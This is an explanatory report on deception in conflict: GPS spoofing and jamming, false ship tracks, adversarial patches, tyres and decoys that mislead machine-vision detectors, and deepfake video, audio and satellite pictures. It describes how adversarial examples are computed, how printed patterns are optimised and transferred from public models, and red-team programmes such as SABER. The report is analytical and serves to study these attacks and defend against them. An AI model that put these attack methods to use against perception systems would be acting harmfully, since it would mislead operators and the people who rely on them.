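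On 23 June, HMS *Defender* actually sailed past Crimea, going about 1.8 nautical miles into the disputed waters. Russia claimed that its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. The destroyer was broadcasting its position over AIS, which left a public record of a steady passage. Global Fishing Watch warns that if the ship had not been broadcasting, a false track could have shown it much closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively.

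### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Sweden's Transport Agency received 55 reports of satellite-navigation interference in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025, according to Polskie Radio. The agency told AFP that the source was on Russian territory (*Sweden Accuses Russia of Widespread GPS Jamming Over Baltic Sea*, 2025). In a report to the UN's aviation body, Sweden and five neighbouring states counted 122,607 affected flights between January and April 2025, according to Defence Matters.

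A measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had recorded 30 cases of GPS interference by August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026). One cargo ship had no usable GPS for a whole day in July, and its crew steered by hand with a magnetic compass. The Finnish regulator Traficom also recorded more interference that spring, but cautioned that its monitoring had improved, so its figures for different years aren't comparable.

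Much of this interference may affect ships and airliners only incidentally. *Finland warns of increased GPS jamming in Baltic waters, blames Russia* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026) reports that a Finnish coast guard commander said Russia was jamming to protect its ports from Ukrainian attacks. In late November, interference around Stockholm coincided with a drone attack on the Russian cargo ship *Sparta II* in the Gulf of Finland. Sweden's Transport Agency declined to blame another state without concrete evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Danish naval officer suspected Russia, while an analyst traced the signal to a ship at sea with its tracker off. Both could be right, since a state can put a jammer on a ship.

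There are no comparable figures for Ukraine, where jamming is probably heaviest. The Baltic counts rely largely on airliners, which have not flown over Ukraine since February 2022.

In the Gulf, interference rose sharply when the Iran war began. The shipping intelligence firm Windward found more than 1,100 ships affected on 28 February, according to *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Some falsely appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Lloyd's List Intelligence, which evidently counts differently, had logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels by 3 March, most lasting three to four hours. Iran may not have caused all the interference. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* thought that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might also have been transmitting false signals to divert satellite-guided weapons.

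An expert told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). That figure must include many ships at anchor or sailing elsewhere in the Gulf, because far fewer pass through the strait. UKMTO, the British office that warns merchant ships of danger, counted 1,450 full transits between 28 February and 6 August, or about nine a day, in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), though it missed ships that had switched AIS off. UKMTO also said that reports of interference were below their March peak, and that missiles and drones now seemed the greater danger.

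Few accidents have a proven link to false signals. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 while spoofing repeatedly changed its reported position. The Maritime Executive's *New Warning of Numerous Reports of Global Navigation and AIS Interference* (2025) says the grounding was widely blamed on jamming. Finnish traffic controllers prevented eight possible groundings in 2025, but Demokraatti's *Fintraffic* (2026) notes that interference may not have played a part in all of them.

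### A vehicle with nobody to doubt the position

People on the yacht could feel the turn and look at the wake. An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to notice a turn, and its autopilot will correct a false drift as readily as a real one. Bhatti and Humphreys observe that designers of autonomous craft have generally assumed that satellite signals are available and trustworthy.

Human navigators are not a dependable check either. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable came loose on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, and the system switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. The ship drifted 31 km off course over the voyage from Bermuda. The officers misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and carried on after a lookout saw discoloured water ahead, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket. GPS had been so reliable that the crew trusted the display over what they could see, which is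 a case of automation bias. There has been little research on how people respond to spoofing. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), which tested student pilots, describes itself as a first step.

AI can reduce dependence on satellites. In image-based navigation, a drone photographs the ground. Software then finds features such as road junctions and riverbanks, matches them with a stored map and works out the drone's position. A radio jammer can't interfere with this. But the method works badly in fog, over snow or over open sea, and a bombed town may no longer resemble its map. An opponent can also mislead the software by altering what the camera sees, as with other kinds of image recognition.

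Machine learning can also look for signs of spoofing in the satellite signals themselves. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) finds this promising but lists serious obstacles. Realistic training examples are scarce, small drones have little computing power, and detectors are hard to test under real flight conditions.

The survey also suggests that drones in a swarm could compare their observations. This would expose an attack on one drone, but an attacker could shift the whole swarm by the same amount, so that the distances between the drones stay correct. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) addresses this using the fact that a nearby transmitter is in a slightly different direction from each drone, whereas a satellite is so far away that its direction is nearly the same for all of them.

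### What each defence fails to stop

Authentication adds a code to the satellite's message that only the system's operator can produce, and Galileo now does this for civilian users. A receiver that checks the code will reject an invented message, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. Strong jamming also degraded the authentication in Finnish research reported in *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) by RNTF, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS. A receiver that then falls back on unauthenticated signals has the weakness that some experts suspected in the RQ-170.

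An inertial system measures acceleration and rotation and works out movement without any outside signal, so a sudden jump in the GPS position is easy to catch. However, its own errors grow with time. A constant error a in measured acceleration produces a position error of roughly ½ × a × t² after t seconds. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, chosen only as an example, the result is:

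| Time without a trustworthy fix | Position error |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.8 m |
| 10 minutes | 180 m |
| 1 hour | 6.5 km |

An attacker who shifts the position slowly enough can avoid detection, because the shift stays within the inertial system's uncertainty. Better sensors force the attacker to shift the position more slowly, but they are expensive and often too heavy for a small drone.

Several antennas can expose spoofing by showing where signals come from, because real satellites are spread across the sky while a single spoofer sends all its signals from one direction. Bhatti and Humphreys thought this the most promising near-term defence for ships, which have the room and the money for it. A second GPS unit kept only as a spare doesn't help, because it accepts the same false signals. An attacker with several transmitters in different places could imitate the spread of real satellites,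 though coordinating them would be difficult. Detecting an attack also doesn't reveal the ship's true position.

Crews need another way to navigate when they can't trust satellite signals. In October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised mariners to practise with radar, landmarks and the stars, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. Armies would find this harder. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told a parliamentary hearing that soldiers could fight with maps and compasses, but not efficiently, because about 3,000 systems in a brigade depend on space.

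None of these defences would have stopped the false tracks of 2021, because the ships' receivers were working normally. Websites would need to verify who sends them data, or compare it with satellite images as Global Fishing Watch did.

### Where the signals got through

The sensing step failed in both Texas tests, and the autopilot or crew then responded correctly to a false position. In 2021, the sensing step failed for people watching the tracking sites, but not for the warships.

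At 0.5 metres a second, the yacht needed about seven minutes to drift 200 metres. Comparing its satellite position with dead reckoning every four minutes was frequent enough in theory, but couldn't distinguish the attack from a current. The hovering drone reacted almost at once, so only the safety pilot had time to intervene. A webcam could disprove the 2021 voyage within minutes, but the satellites that Global Fishing Watch used pass over a given place in Europe only about every other day, and a navy that had to respond to a reported incursion might not have been able to wait that long.

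People on the yacht noticed the turn, and software detected the faster stage only afterwards. In 2021, webcam viewers, the Swedish navy and civilian analysts exposed the false tracks. No public evidence shows that anyone caught the error, if there was one, before the RQ-170 landed.

The Texas drone test provides strong evidence that automation turned a false position into real movement, although the autopilot used no machine learning. The evidence for the RQ-170 is weak and disputed. The 2021 tracks probably came from a simulation program, and nothing indicates that AI produced them.

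## Decoys and altered images that mislead machine vision

Fooling a camera can take much less precision than counterfeiting a GPS signal, which has to match the real one very closely. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test of a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to warn an infantry squad of people approaching. For six days, US Marines walked around in front of the system's sensor so that engineers could collect training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected, and all of them succeeded, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

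Two Marines fooled a DARPA robot by somersaulting for 300 metres, and two more by hiding under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and "walked like a fir tree", according to a book passage quoted in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*.

Scharre heard this from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and the account depends on Root's memory. Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023.

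### What the model had learned

During training, the program adjusted itself until it could separate pictures with people from pictures without them. Nearly every person in those pictures was a Marine on foot, so detecting an upright shape with moving legs was enough to get the answer right. The six days of data didn't require the program to learn to recognize a person under a box.

Engineers call it distributional shift when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. This can make the system brittle. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that performance can collapse even after changes that a human would expect not to matter. They add that testing can hide the problem. For example, if engineers keep tuning a system on European test ranges, it may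 do badly in the tropics even though its training data included tropical pictures.

DARPA's engineers could have added somersaults to the training data, but the next group of Marines would have tried something else. Fog and snow also cause distributional shift, but adversaries deliberately search for a model's weaknesses.

### How tiny changes add up

The Marines found the system's weaknesses by guessing, but someone who knows how a model works can calculate how to alter a picture so that the model misclassifies it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

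Suppose a simple program has to decide whether a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels shows a tank. Each pixel has a brightness x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The program multiplies each brightness by a weight w that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

A score above zero means "tank". Some weights are positive and others negative, and their average size is 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001 on average, but all 10,000 push in the same direction:

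10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The picture's score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the program no longer reports a tank. A person would probably see no difference, because each pixel's brightness has changed by a hundredth of the range from black to white.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because most of the changes cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the noise typically moves the score by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundred times less than the calculated change. This is why a model can classify a grainy picture correctly and still fail on one that looks perfect. A sharper camera doesn't solve the problem, because with four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, the calculated change would be 200 times as effective as noise.

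### Why deep networks share the weakness

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) why small changes to a picture can mislead image recognition. Modern systems use deep networks, which pass a picture through many layers. Each layer consists mostly of weighted sums, joined by functions that are straight lines over much of their range. For small changes to one picture, the whole network therefore behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its pixels. An attacker can work out how much each pixel affects the result with the same mathematics that engineers use to train the network.

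Attackers often don't have the target model's weights, but they may still succeed by calculating the change to the image on a model of their own, because models trained on similar pictures tend to pick up similar patterns. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) add in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that developers often save money by adapting a large public model, for example to recognise military aircraft. The adaptation changes only a small part of the network, so anyone can download the public model and look for weaknesses that probably remain in the adapted one.

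An attack that fools one model doesn't always fool another. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* that patterns designed to hide people from the popular detector YOLOv2 work poorly on its successor, YOLOv3. Feldman and his co-authors recommend using several different models for the same task, so that one trick is less likely to defeat them all.

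### Printed patterns on real vehicles

An opponent can print a pattern and attach it to a vehicle to mislead an enemy's machine vision, though they normally can't alter the pixels inside the camera directly. The pattern covers only a small part of the picture but can change the pixels there by any amount. It has to work after printing, in sunlight and from a range of viewpoints, so researchers compute a pattern that is effective on average across many simulated views.

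Du and colleagues tested such patterns on real cars in Australia. They put some on car roofs and laid others on the ground as strips around the car, then filmed from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. Their detector scored each object from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a detection. In their published examples, cars without a pattern scored above 0.9, two cars with roof patterns scored 0.32 and 0.40, and one surrounded by strips scored 0.29.

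The averages varied more. Roof patterns left cars with 20% to 75% of their normal score, according to a table in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026). The table's listed source is the 2021 study, so the two papers report the same experiment on real cars. The ground strips worked better than the roof patterns in simulation but worse outdoors, perhaps because they have to be placed exactly right to work.

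A team led by RAND, an American research institute, found that printed patterns meant to mislead object detectors were "entirely ineffective" in drone footage. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drove a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The sun caused glare, the Jeep threw up dust, and trees partly hid it. The team recorded 22 videos and ran four versions of a detector on them.

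The two teams gave their attackers different advantages. The Australians computed their patterns from pictures of the same street and car park where they later tested them. The RAND team used pictures from other places and filmed from at least twice the height. A real attacker may well know where she will park her vehicles but can't choose how high the enemy's drone flies. The RAND team admits that its tests were not comprehensive, that it judged some results by eye, and that none of its detectors was among the best available.

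### Distance, angle and weather

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the effect of viewpoint in simulation. They limited their patterns to colours that a particular printer could actually produce, and attacked a program that decides for each pixel whether it belongs to a vehicle. With the camera looking almost straight down, the results were:

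| Height of the camera | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Height matters because a camera loses more fine detail from higher up. At one setting, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre pattern was only about 36 pixels wide. Across all heights, 29% of attacks succeeded when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, and none succeeded when it was more than 60 degrees off. Lighting made less difference, with success rates between 11% and 17% from morning to evening.

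These rates apply to a model the attacker knew completely. Against four ordinary object detectors, the computed pattern was never more than 2.6 percentage points better than an unoptimised decal of the same size.

The team then printed the decal, stuck it on two model cars and photographed them from scaled distances. The decal failed in all 21 photographs within the simulated range of heights, and its only success came at a closer distance. A decal that truly worked 12% of the time, as this one did in the simulation, would still fail in all 21 about one time in 15, so the result doesn't prove that the pattern is useless.

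Patterns that hide people have an even shorter range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its printed patterns worked best when the wearer stood 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera, which is closer than an infantryman would usually want to be.

Bad weather can hide a vehicle from a detector even if the vehicle has no deceptive pattern on it. Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and lighting changes to aerial pictures of cars. They measured detection by mean average precision, which combines how many of the cars the detector found with how many of its detections were correct.

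| Pictures | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Clear, no pattern | 56% |
| Simulated weather, no pattern | 34% |
| Clear, random pattern on the roof | 20% |
| Clear, computed pattern on the roof | 6% |

Weather cut the detector's performance by about two fifths, and a random pattern cut it by almost two thirds. The computed pattern was the most effective, but much of the drop came from having something unfamiliar on the roof. These patterns existed only in software. Woo and Lee conclude that an attacker gains nothing by including weather when computing a pattern. The detector's confidence scores support this, but by mean average precision the patterns that included weather worked better in every comparison.

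*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) studied printed patterns on the hulls of small uncrewed boats. The patterns made a smaller detector miss 6 of 33 boats (18%) and a larger one miss 8 of 35 (23%). Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points, while rough water had little effect on it.

However, no pattern made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless, and the boats still appeared on radar. A radar track with nothing on camera is suspicious, so a boat that hides from the camera may draw attention. The study therefore treats ordinary physical disguise, which makes a hostile boat look harmless, as the more serious threat.

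### Tyres on bombers

In 2023 Russian crews began laying car tyres on the wings and fuselages of bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports an explanation that Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, gave in September 2024. She said many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above once there are tyres on its wings. Some observers had thought the tyres were meant as armour against drones.

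Ukraine had acquired missiles that might be vulnerable to this. The British-French Storm Shadow has an infrared camera that compares the scene ahead with stored images as the missile nears its target. Changing the target's outline might mislead this kind of seeker, which jamming doesn't affect. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. The War Zone's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* suggests the Black Sea Fleet had the same purpose when it blacked out large parts of its warships with paint that reduces their infrared signature.

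Moore called the tyres on Russian bombers a "classic unclassified example" of what confuses computer vision. The War Zone treats her remark as confirmation of Russia's motive, but it is weaker than evidence of what Russian commanders intended. There is also no public evidence that tyres made a missile miss a bomber. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers at several Russian bases, and video from the drones showed tyres on some of the wings. Human pilots steered most of those drones and could still recognise a bomber.

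Moore was more concerned about how quickly each side can adapt. A soldier who notices the tyres should be able to label new pictures and have the model retrained. She argued that if this takes six months and the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day, the effort is mostly wasted.

Retraining can be much faster than six months. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, says that in the early weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion, the American algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite pictures and had contractors retrain the software overnight, using the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv, and it started to find targets. But the column was large and real, and it stayed on the road for days. Pictures of a new disguise are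 harder to collect because someone has to recognise the disguise first.

### Wooden and inflatable launchers

A decoy causes the opposite error by making an observer report a target where there is none. Ukraine has used more decoys than Russia. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks, according to Ukrainian officials. Inflatech, a Czech company, makes inflatable versions of the same launcher.

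Those wooden copies are weak evidence about AI. Russian drones spotted them and sent back video, so people watching it probably mistook them for launchers. Recognition software might do better or worse. A person and the software would get the same information from a flat picture of a good copy, but the person might wonder why the launcher hasn't moved for days.

The value of decoys depends on how many of them the observer rejects:

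share of strikes on real targets = R × a ÷ (R × a + D × b)

R is the number of real launchers, D the number of decoys, a the chance that the observer accepts a real launcher as a target, and b the chance that the observer accepts a decoy. With 10 launchers, 30 decoys and an observer who can't tell them apart, only 25% of strikes hit something real. If software accepts 90% of the real launchers and only 20% of the decoys, the share rises to 9 ÷ 15, or 60%. (These figures are invented.)

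General David Allvin, then the head of the US Air Force, expected software to improve in this way. He said that an inflatable F-35 alone would fool nobody, and that decoys would have to imitate the heat, radio signals and daily routine of a real aircraft. Such decoys cost more than a simple inflatable but still far less than an F-35.

### Maven's recognition against human analysts

Project Maven, the programme that produced the targeting software used in Iran, sent its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. After a week of trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

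In tests reported later, Maven scored lower, identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a news summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The summary adds that Maven did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. The earlier and later tests probably used different pictures and objects, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy fell. Neither figure measures how often the software reported objects that weren't there.

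In normal use, analysts and software work together. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explains that computer vision puts a yellow box around a possible target and analysts then confirm or reject the label. How well this works depends on what the analysts look at. Suppose that the rates of 60% and 84% still hold and that the software and analysts make mistakes independently.

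| Who looks at what | Objects correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Analysts check only what Maven marks | 0.60 × 0.84 = 50% |
| Analysts also search every picture themselves | 1 − (0.40 × 0.16) = 94% |

In the first arrangement, the team finds fewer objects than the analysts would alone, though the calculation probably overstates the loss a little because a yellow box makes an object easier to identify. The second arrangement is impossible on a large scale. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

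Software that is fooled by a decoy at least marks it with a yellow box, and a person then checks it. But if a disguise works, the software doesn't mark the vehicle underneath, so nobody checks it and the analysts don't know they have missed anything.

CSIS reports that Maven as a whole performs dramatically better than it did in 2024, but gives no new recognition rate. Manson says that engineers also adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships from a drone. The algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, but automatic target recognition on these drones has not succeeded so far. She blames late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, problems that can arise without any enemy interference.

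### Do computed patterns matter?

Hartnett's team suspected that researchers had overstated the danger of adversarial examples. Such an attack matters only if it works better than cheaper methods, and armies already know how to hide a truck under a net or build a fake one out of plywood. Similarly, covering a stop sign with a plastic sheet keeps a self-driving car from recognizing it.

Ordinary conditions cause large errors too. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that two standard detectors lost 30% and 50% of their performance when researchers switched them from ground-level to aerial images. In a simulation in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), a detector's score for an undisguised vehicle fell from 98% with a level camera to 45% with the camera 60 degrees above. A vehicle with an older type of computed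 camouflage also scored 45% at that angle, so the camouflage did not help the attacker there. From high up, the camera cannot see the wheels, which are an important clue.

The sceptics are mostly right about today's battlefields. The Marines used a box and the Russians used tyres, and neither had to know anything about the software. Computed patterns have worked on real vehicles mainly when researchers knew the detector in full and filmed from fairly low down. A vehicle also has to stay hidden for more than one frame. If a pattern made the detector miss 23% of frames at random, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about one in 2.4 million. In practice the chance would be higher, because consecutive frames are almost the same picture and the misses would cluster.

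There are still two reasons not to dismiss computed patterns. First, an opponent may obtain the detector. Du and colleagues point out that it may be based on open-source software, and armies regularly lose drones in combat, some with the recognition software on board. Second, a computed pattern can be added to cheap methods. A camouflage net needs some pattern anyway, and in Woo and Lee's simulation the computed pattern did considerably better than a random one.

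### GARD and SABER

DARPA started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. At the time, most defences stopped only the kind of attack their designers had in mind. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 by defeating 13 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. GARD aimed to develop defences that worked against many kinds of attack, along with a theory of how robust a model can be.

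GARD's most visible results are tools for testing, including a test platform called Armory, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had begun, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in everyday places. By 2024 DARPA was passing the tools on to the Pentagon's AI office. GARD hasn't produced the general guarantee in its name, and it's doubtful that anyone could. Researchers can sometimes prove that a model's answer won't change if each pixel changes by less than a stated amount, or if a pattern covers less than a stated area. Neither kind of proof covers a disguise as large as a cardboard box over a whole Marine.

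A newer and more practical DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to set up a red team, a group that attacks its own side's equipment to find weaknesses. The team is meant to test AI-enabled drones and ground vehicles with altered objects, poisoned training data, electronic interference and cyberattacks, separately and together. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results, and it may keep them secret because a list of attacks that work would help an opponent.

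### A working camera and a wrong label

In the Marines' test, the sensor recorded the box and the fir tree properly, but the software interpreting its data didn't recognise the people. Tyres and printed patterns are also used to make software misinterpret what a sensor records.

A person watching the video would have become suspicious of a moving box within a few seconds. Walking 300 metres takes about three minutes even at a brisk pace, so there was plenty of time for a check. An analyst with a day's satellite pictures has far too little time to look at everything. When a missile relies on its own seeker in the last seconds of flight, there may be no human check at all.

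The software detected none of the eight Marines, although the people running the test could hear two of them laughing. Commercial satellite pictures showed the tyres within weeks, and people worked out what they might be for.

The Marines' test provides direct evidence that AI caused the failure, but that evidence comes from one official's recollection. Controlled experiments provide strong evidence that altered images can mislead machine vision, but much less evidence that printed patterns work from the heights at which military drones usually fly. The claim that tyres confuse recognition software has official support, but nobody has shown that the tyres saved an aircraft. The evidence on Ukraine's wooden launchers points to human error.

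## Faked voices, video and satellite pictures in crises

Generated voices, videos and satellite pictures are mostly meant to mislead people, including military commanders, whereas tyres and printed patterns are meant to mislead software. A deepfake is a video, picture or recording that someone has made or altered with AI, usually so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. The first deepfakes put a generated face on a body in genuine footage, but some newer ones change only the voice.

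### A surrender nobody obeyed

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a Ukrainian government centre warned that its enemies might be preparing a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. The video appeared two weeks later. Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022) describes a strangely motionless Zelensky who asked his troops in an unfamiliar voice to lay down their weapons.

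Hackers placed the deepfake video of Zelensky on the website of Ukraine 24, a television station, and ran a similar message in the scrolling text of its live broadcast. The text also claimed that Zelensky had fled Kyiv, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). By the end of the day, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had removed the video, and Zelensky had answered on Telegram that Ukraine would not lay down its arms. Accounts on Russian social media kept promoting the video.

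Viewers noticed the wrong accent and a head that didn't fit the body. There are no reports of Ukrainian units surrendering because of the video. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky could reply fast. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Zelenskyy deepfake crude, but still might be a harbinger of dangers ahead* also credited the early warning, known as pre-bunking.

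The hack worried researchers more than the video did. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* that people judge a recording partly by where they find it, and this one was on a real news site. They add that the press widely blamed the Russian government, but that nobody has produced significant evidence of its involvement.

### Four days of fighting between India and Pakistan

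India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025 after a terrorist attack that it blamed on Pakistan, and the two countries announced a ceasefire on 10 May. On the second day of the fighting, a video appeared to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighters. The video used real footage from a press conference in December 2024, but somebody had replaced the sound.

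Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* explains how the Indian fact-checking site exposed the fake video. Its staff noticed that the lips didn't match the words, searched the web for matching frames, and found the original. In both videos, the same journalists sat in the same order and wore the same clothes. By then several Indian news organisations, including the Times of India and News18 Bangla, had reported the admission in the fake as fact. They later rewrote or removed their reports.

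The fake lasted longer on X. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study by ISD, a London institute that monitors extremism and disinformation, found that the most popular copy had 824,800 views by 14 May, four days after the ceasefire announcement. Neither that copy nor the next most popular one had a Community Note, a correction written by users, but a fake of President Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" got one in less than a day. ISD suggests that Chaudhry's lower profile made the fake of him harder to identify. If so, a forger might have more success imitating a general little known abroad than a president.

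Falsehoods made without AI spread further. A post claiming that India had reduced the port of Karachi to ashes received 2 million views, and at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack there. On 9 May the port's own account posted that the port had suffered heavy damage, and the port blamed hackers for the post. In a wider sample, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) found that only 73 of 437 misleading posts on X, or one in six, had a Community Note.

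One fake did reach a senior politician. On 15 May Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that the Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". The British newspaper had published no such article, and the page he cited appears to be AI-generated, according to Geo News' *Fact-Check*. But the fighting had already stopped, and no military decision depended on the quotation.

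### Satellite pictures of the Iran war

A forger can fake a satellite picture by copying a real one from Google Earth and asking an AI tool to add smoke or rubble. Viewers may trust the result because it looks like the product of an expensive system that few people could imitate, and most have little idea what a damaged building should look like from orbit.

During the 2026 war, the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before and after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The post had more than 950,000 views when DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined it. The site was actually an American naval base in Bahrain. The first picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles, and some buildings had changed shape in the second.

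Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite pictures showed the damage. But anyone who learned that the Tehran Times picture was fake might easily have concluded that there was no damage.

DW also found a fake account for MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite pictures. The account had published an image of a burning Qatari refinery in which all the smoke plumes were at nearly the same stage, because somebody had copied one plume several times.

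Such pictures became harder to check because satellite companies restricted their own images to keep armed forces from using them to choose targets. Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, raised its delay for sharp images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery*. The whole India–Pakistan conflict lasted less than a third of that time, so under a two-week delay, sharp images of it would have arrived only after it ended.

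A government with its own satellites wouldn't have to wait, but smaller states and newspapers often depend on commercial pictures. Governments also use open sources, as the analyst with the chatbot did in the Chinese ship case, so a fake picture could reach an intelligence report indirectly.

### A private message from a false minister

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under a name that looked like US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's official email address. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left AI-generated voice messages for at least two of them. These details come from a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The department warned its embassies on 3 July, up to three weeks after the account appeared.

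The department thought the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. The cable did not identify the recipients, according to an AP report in Fortune (2025), and there is no public account of how they responded. An invitation to chat on Signal would not have seemed strange, because Rubio and other American officials had used a Signal group in March to discuss strikes in Yemen, and had accidentally added a journalist to it.

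Impersonating an official to other officials is dangerous because the fake is harder to expose than one aimed at the public. Thousands of people saw the Zelensky video, and any of them could notice the accent. Zelensky also knew about it and could respond. A voice message sent to one foreign minister is heard only by that minister, and the real Rubio may not find out about it for weeks.

The impostor can also lie about intentions, which are hard to check independently. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* notes that President Kennedy's main question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union would go, which counting its missiles could not answer. Leaders try to learn each other's intentions by talking, and the May 2025 ceasefire between India and Pakistan followed a telephone call between a general from each country.

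A government that has received one faked call has reason to doubt the next genuine one. If the real minister called to say that she had never threatened anyone, she would sound the same as the impostor, and the government could not tell from the voice which caller was real.

### The call to President Zardari

The most serious known case of this kind involved no AI. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He threatened military action unless Pakistan acted at once against the people behind the attack.

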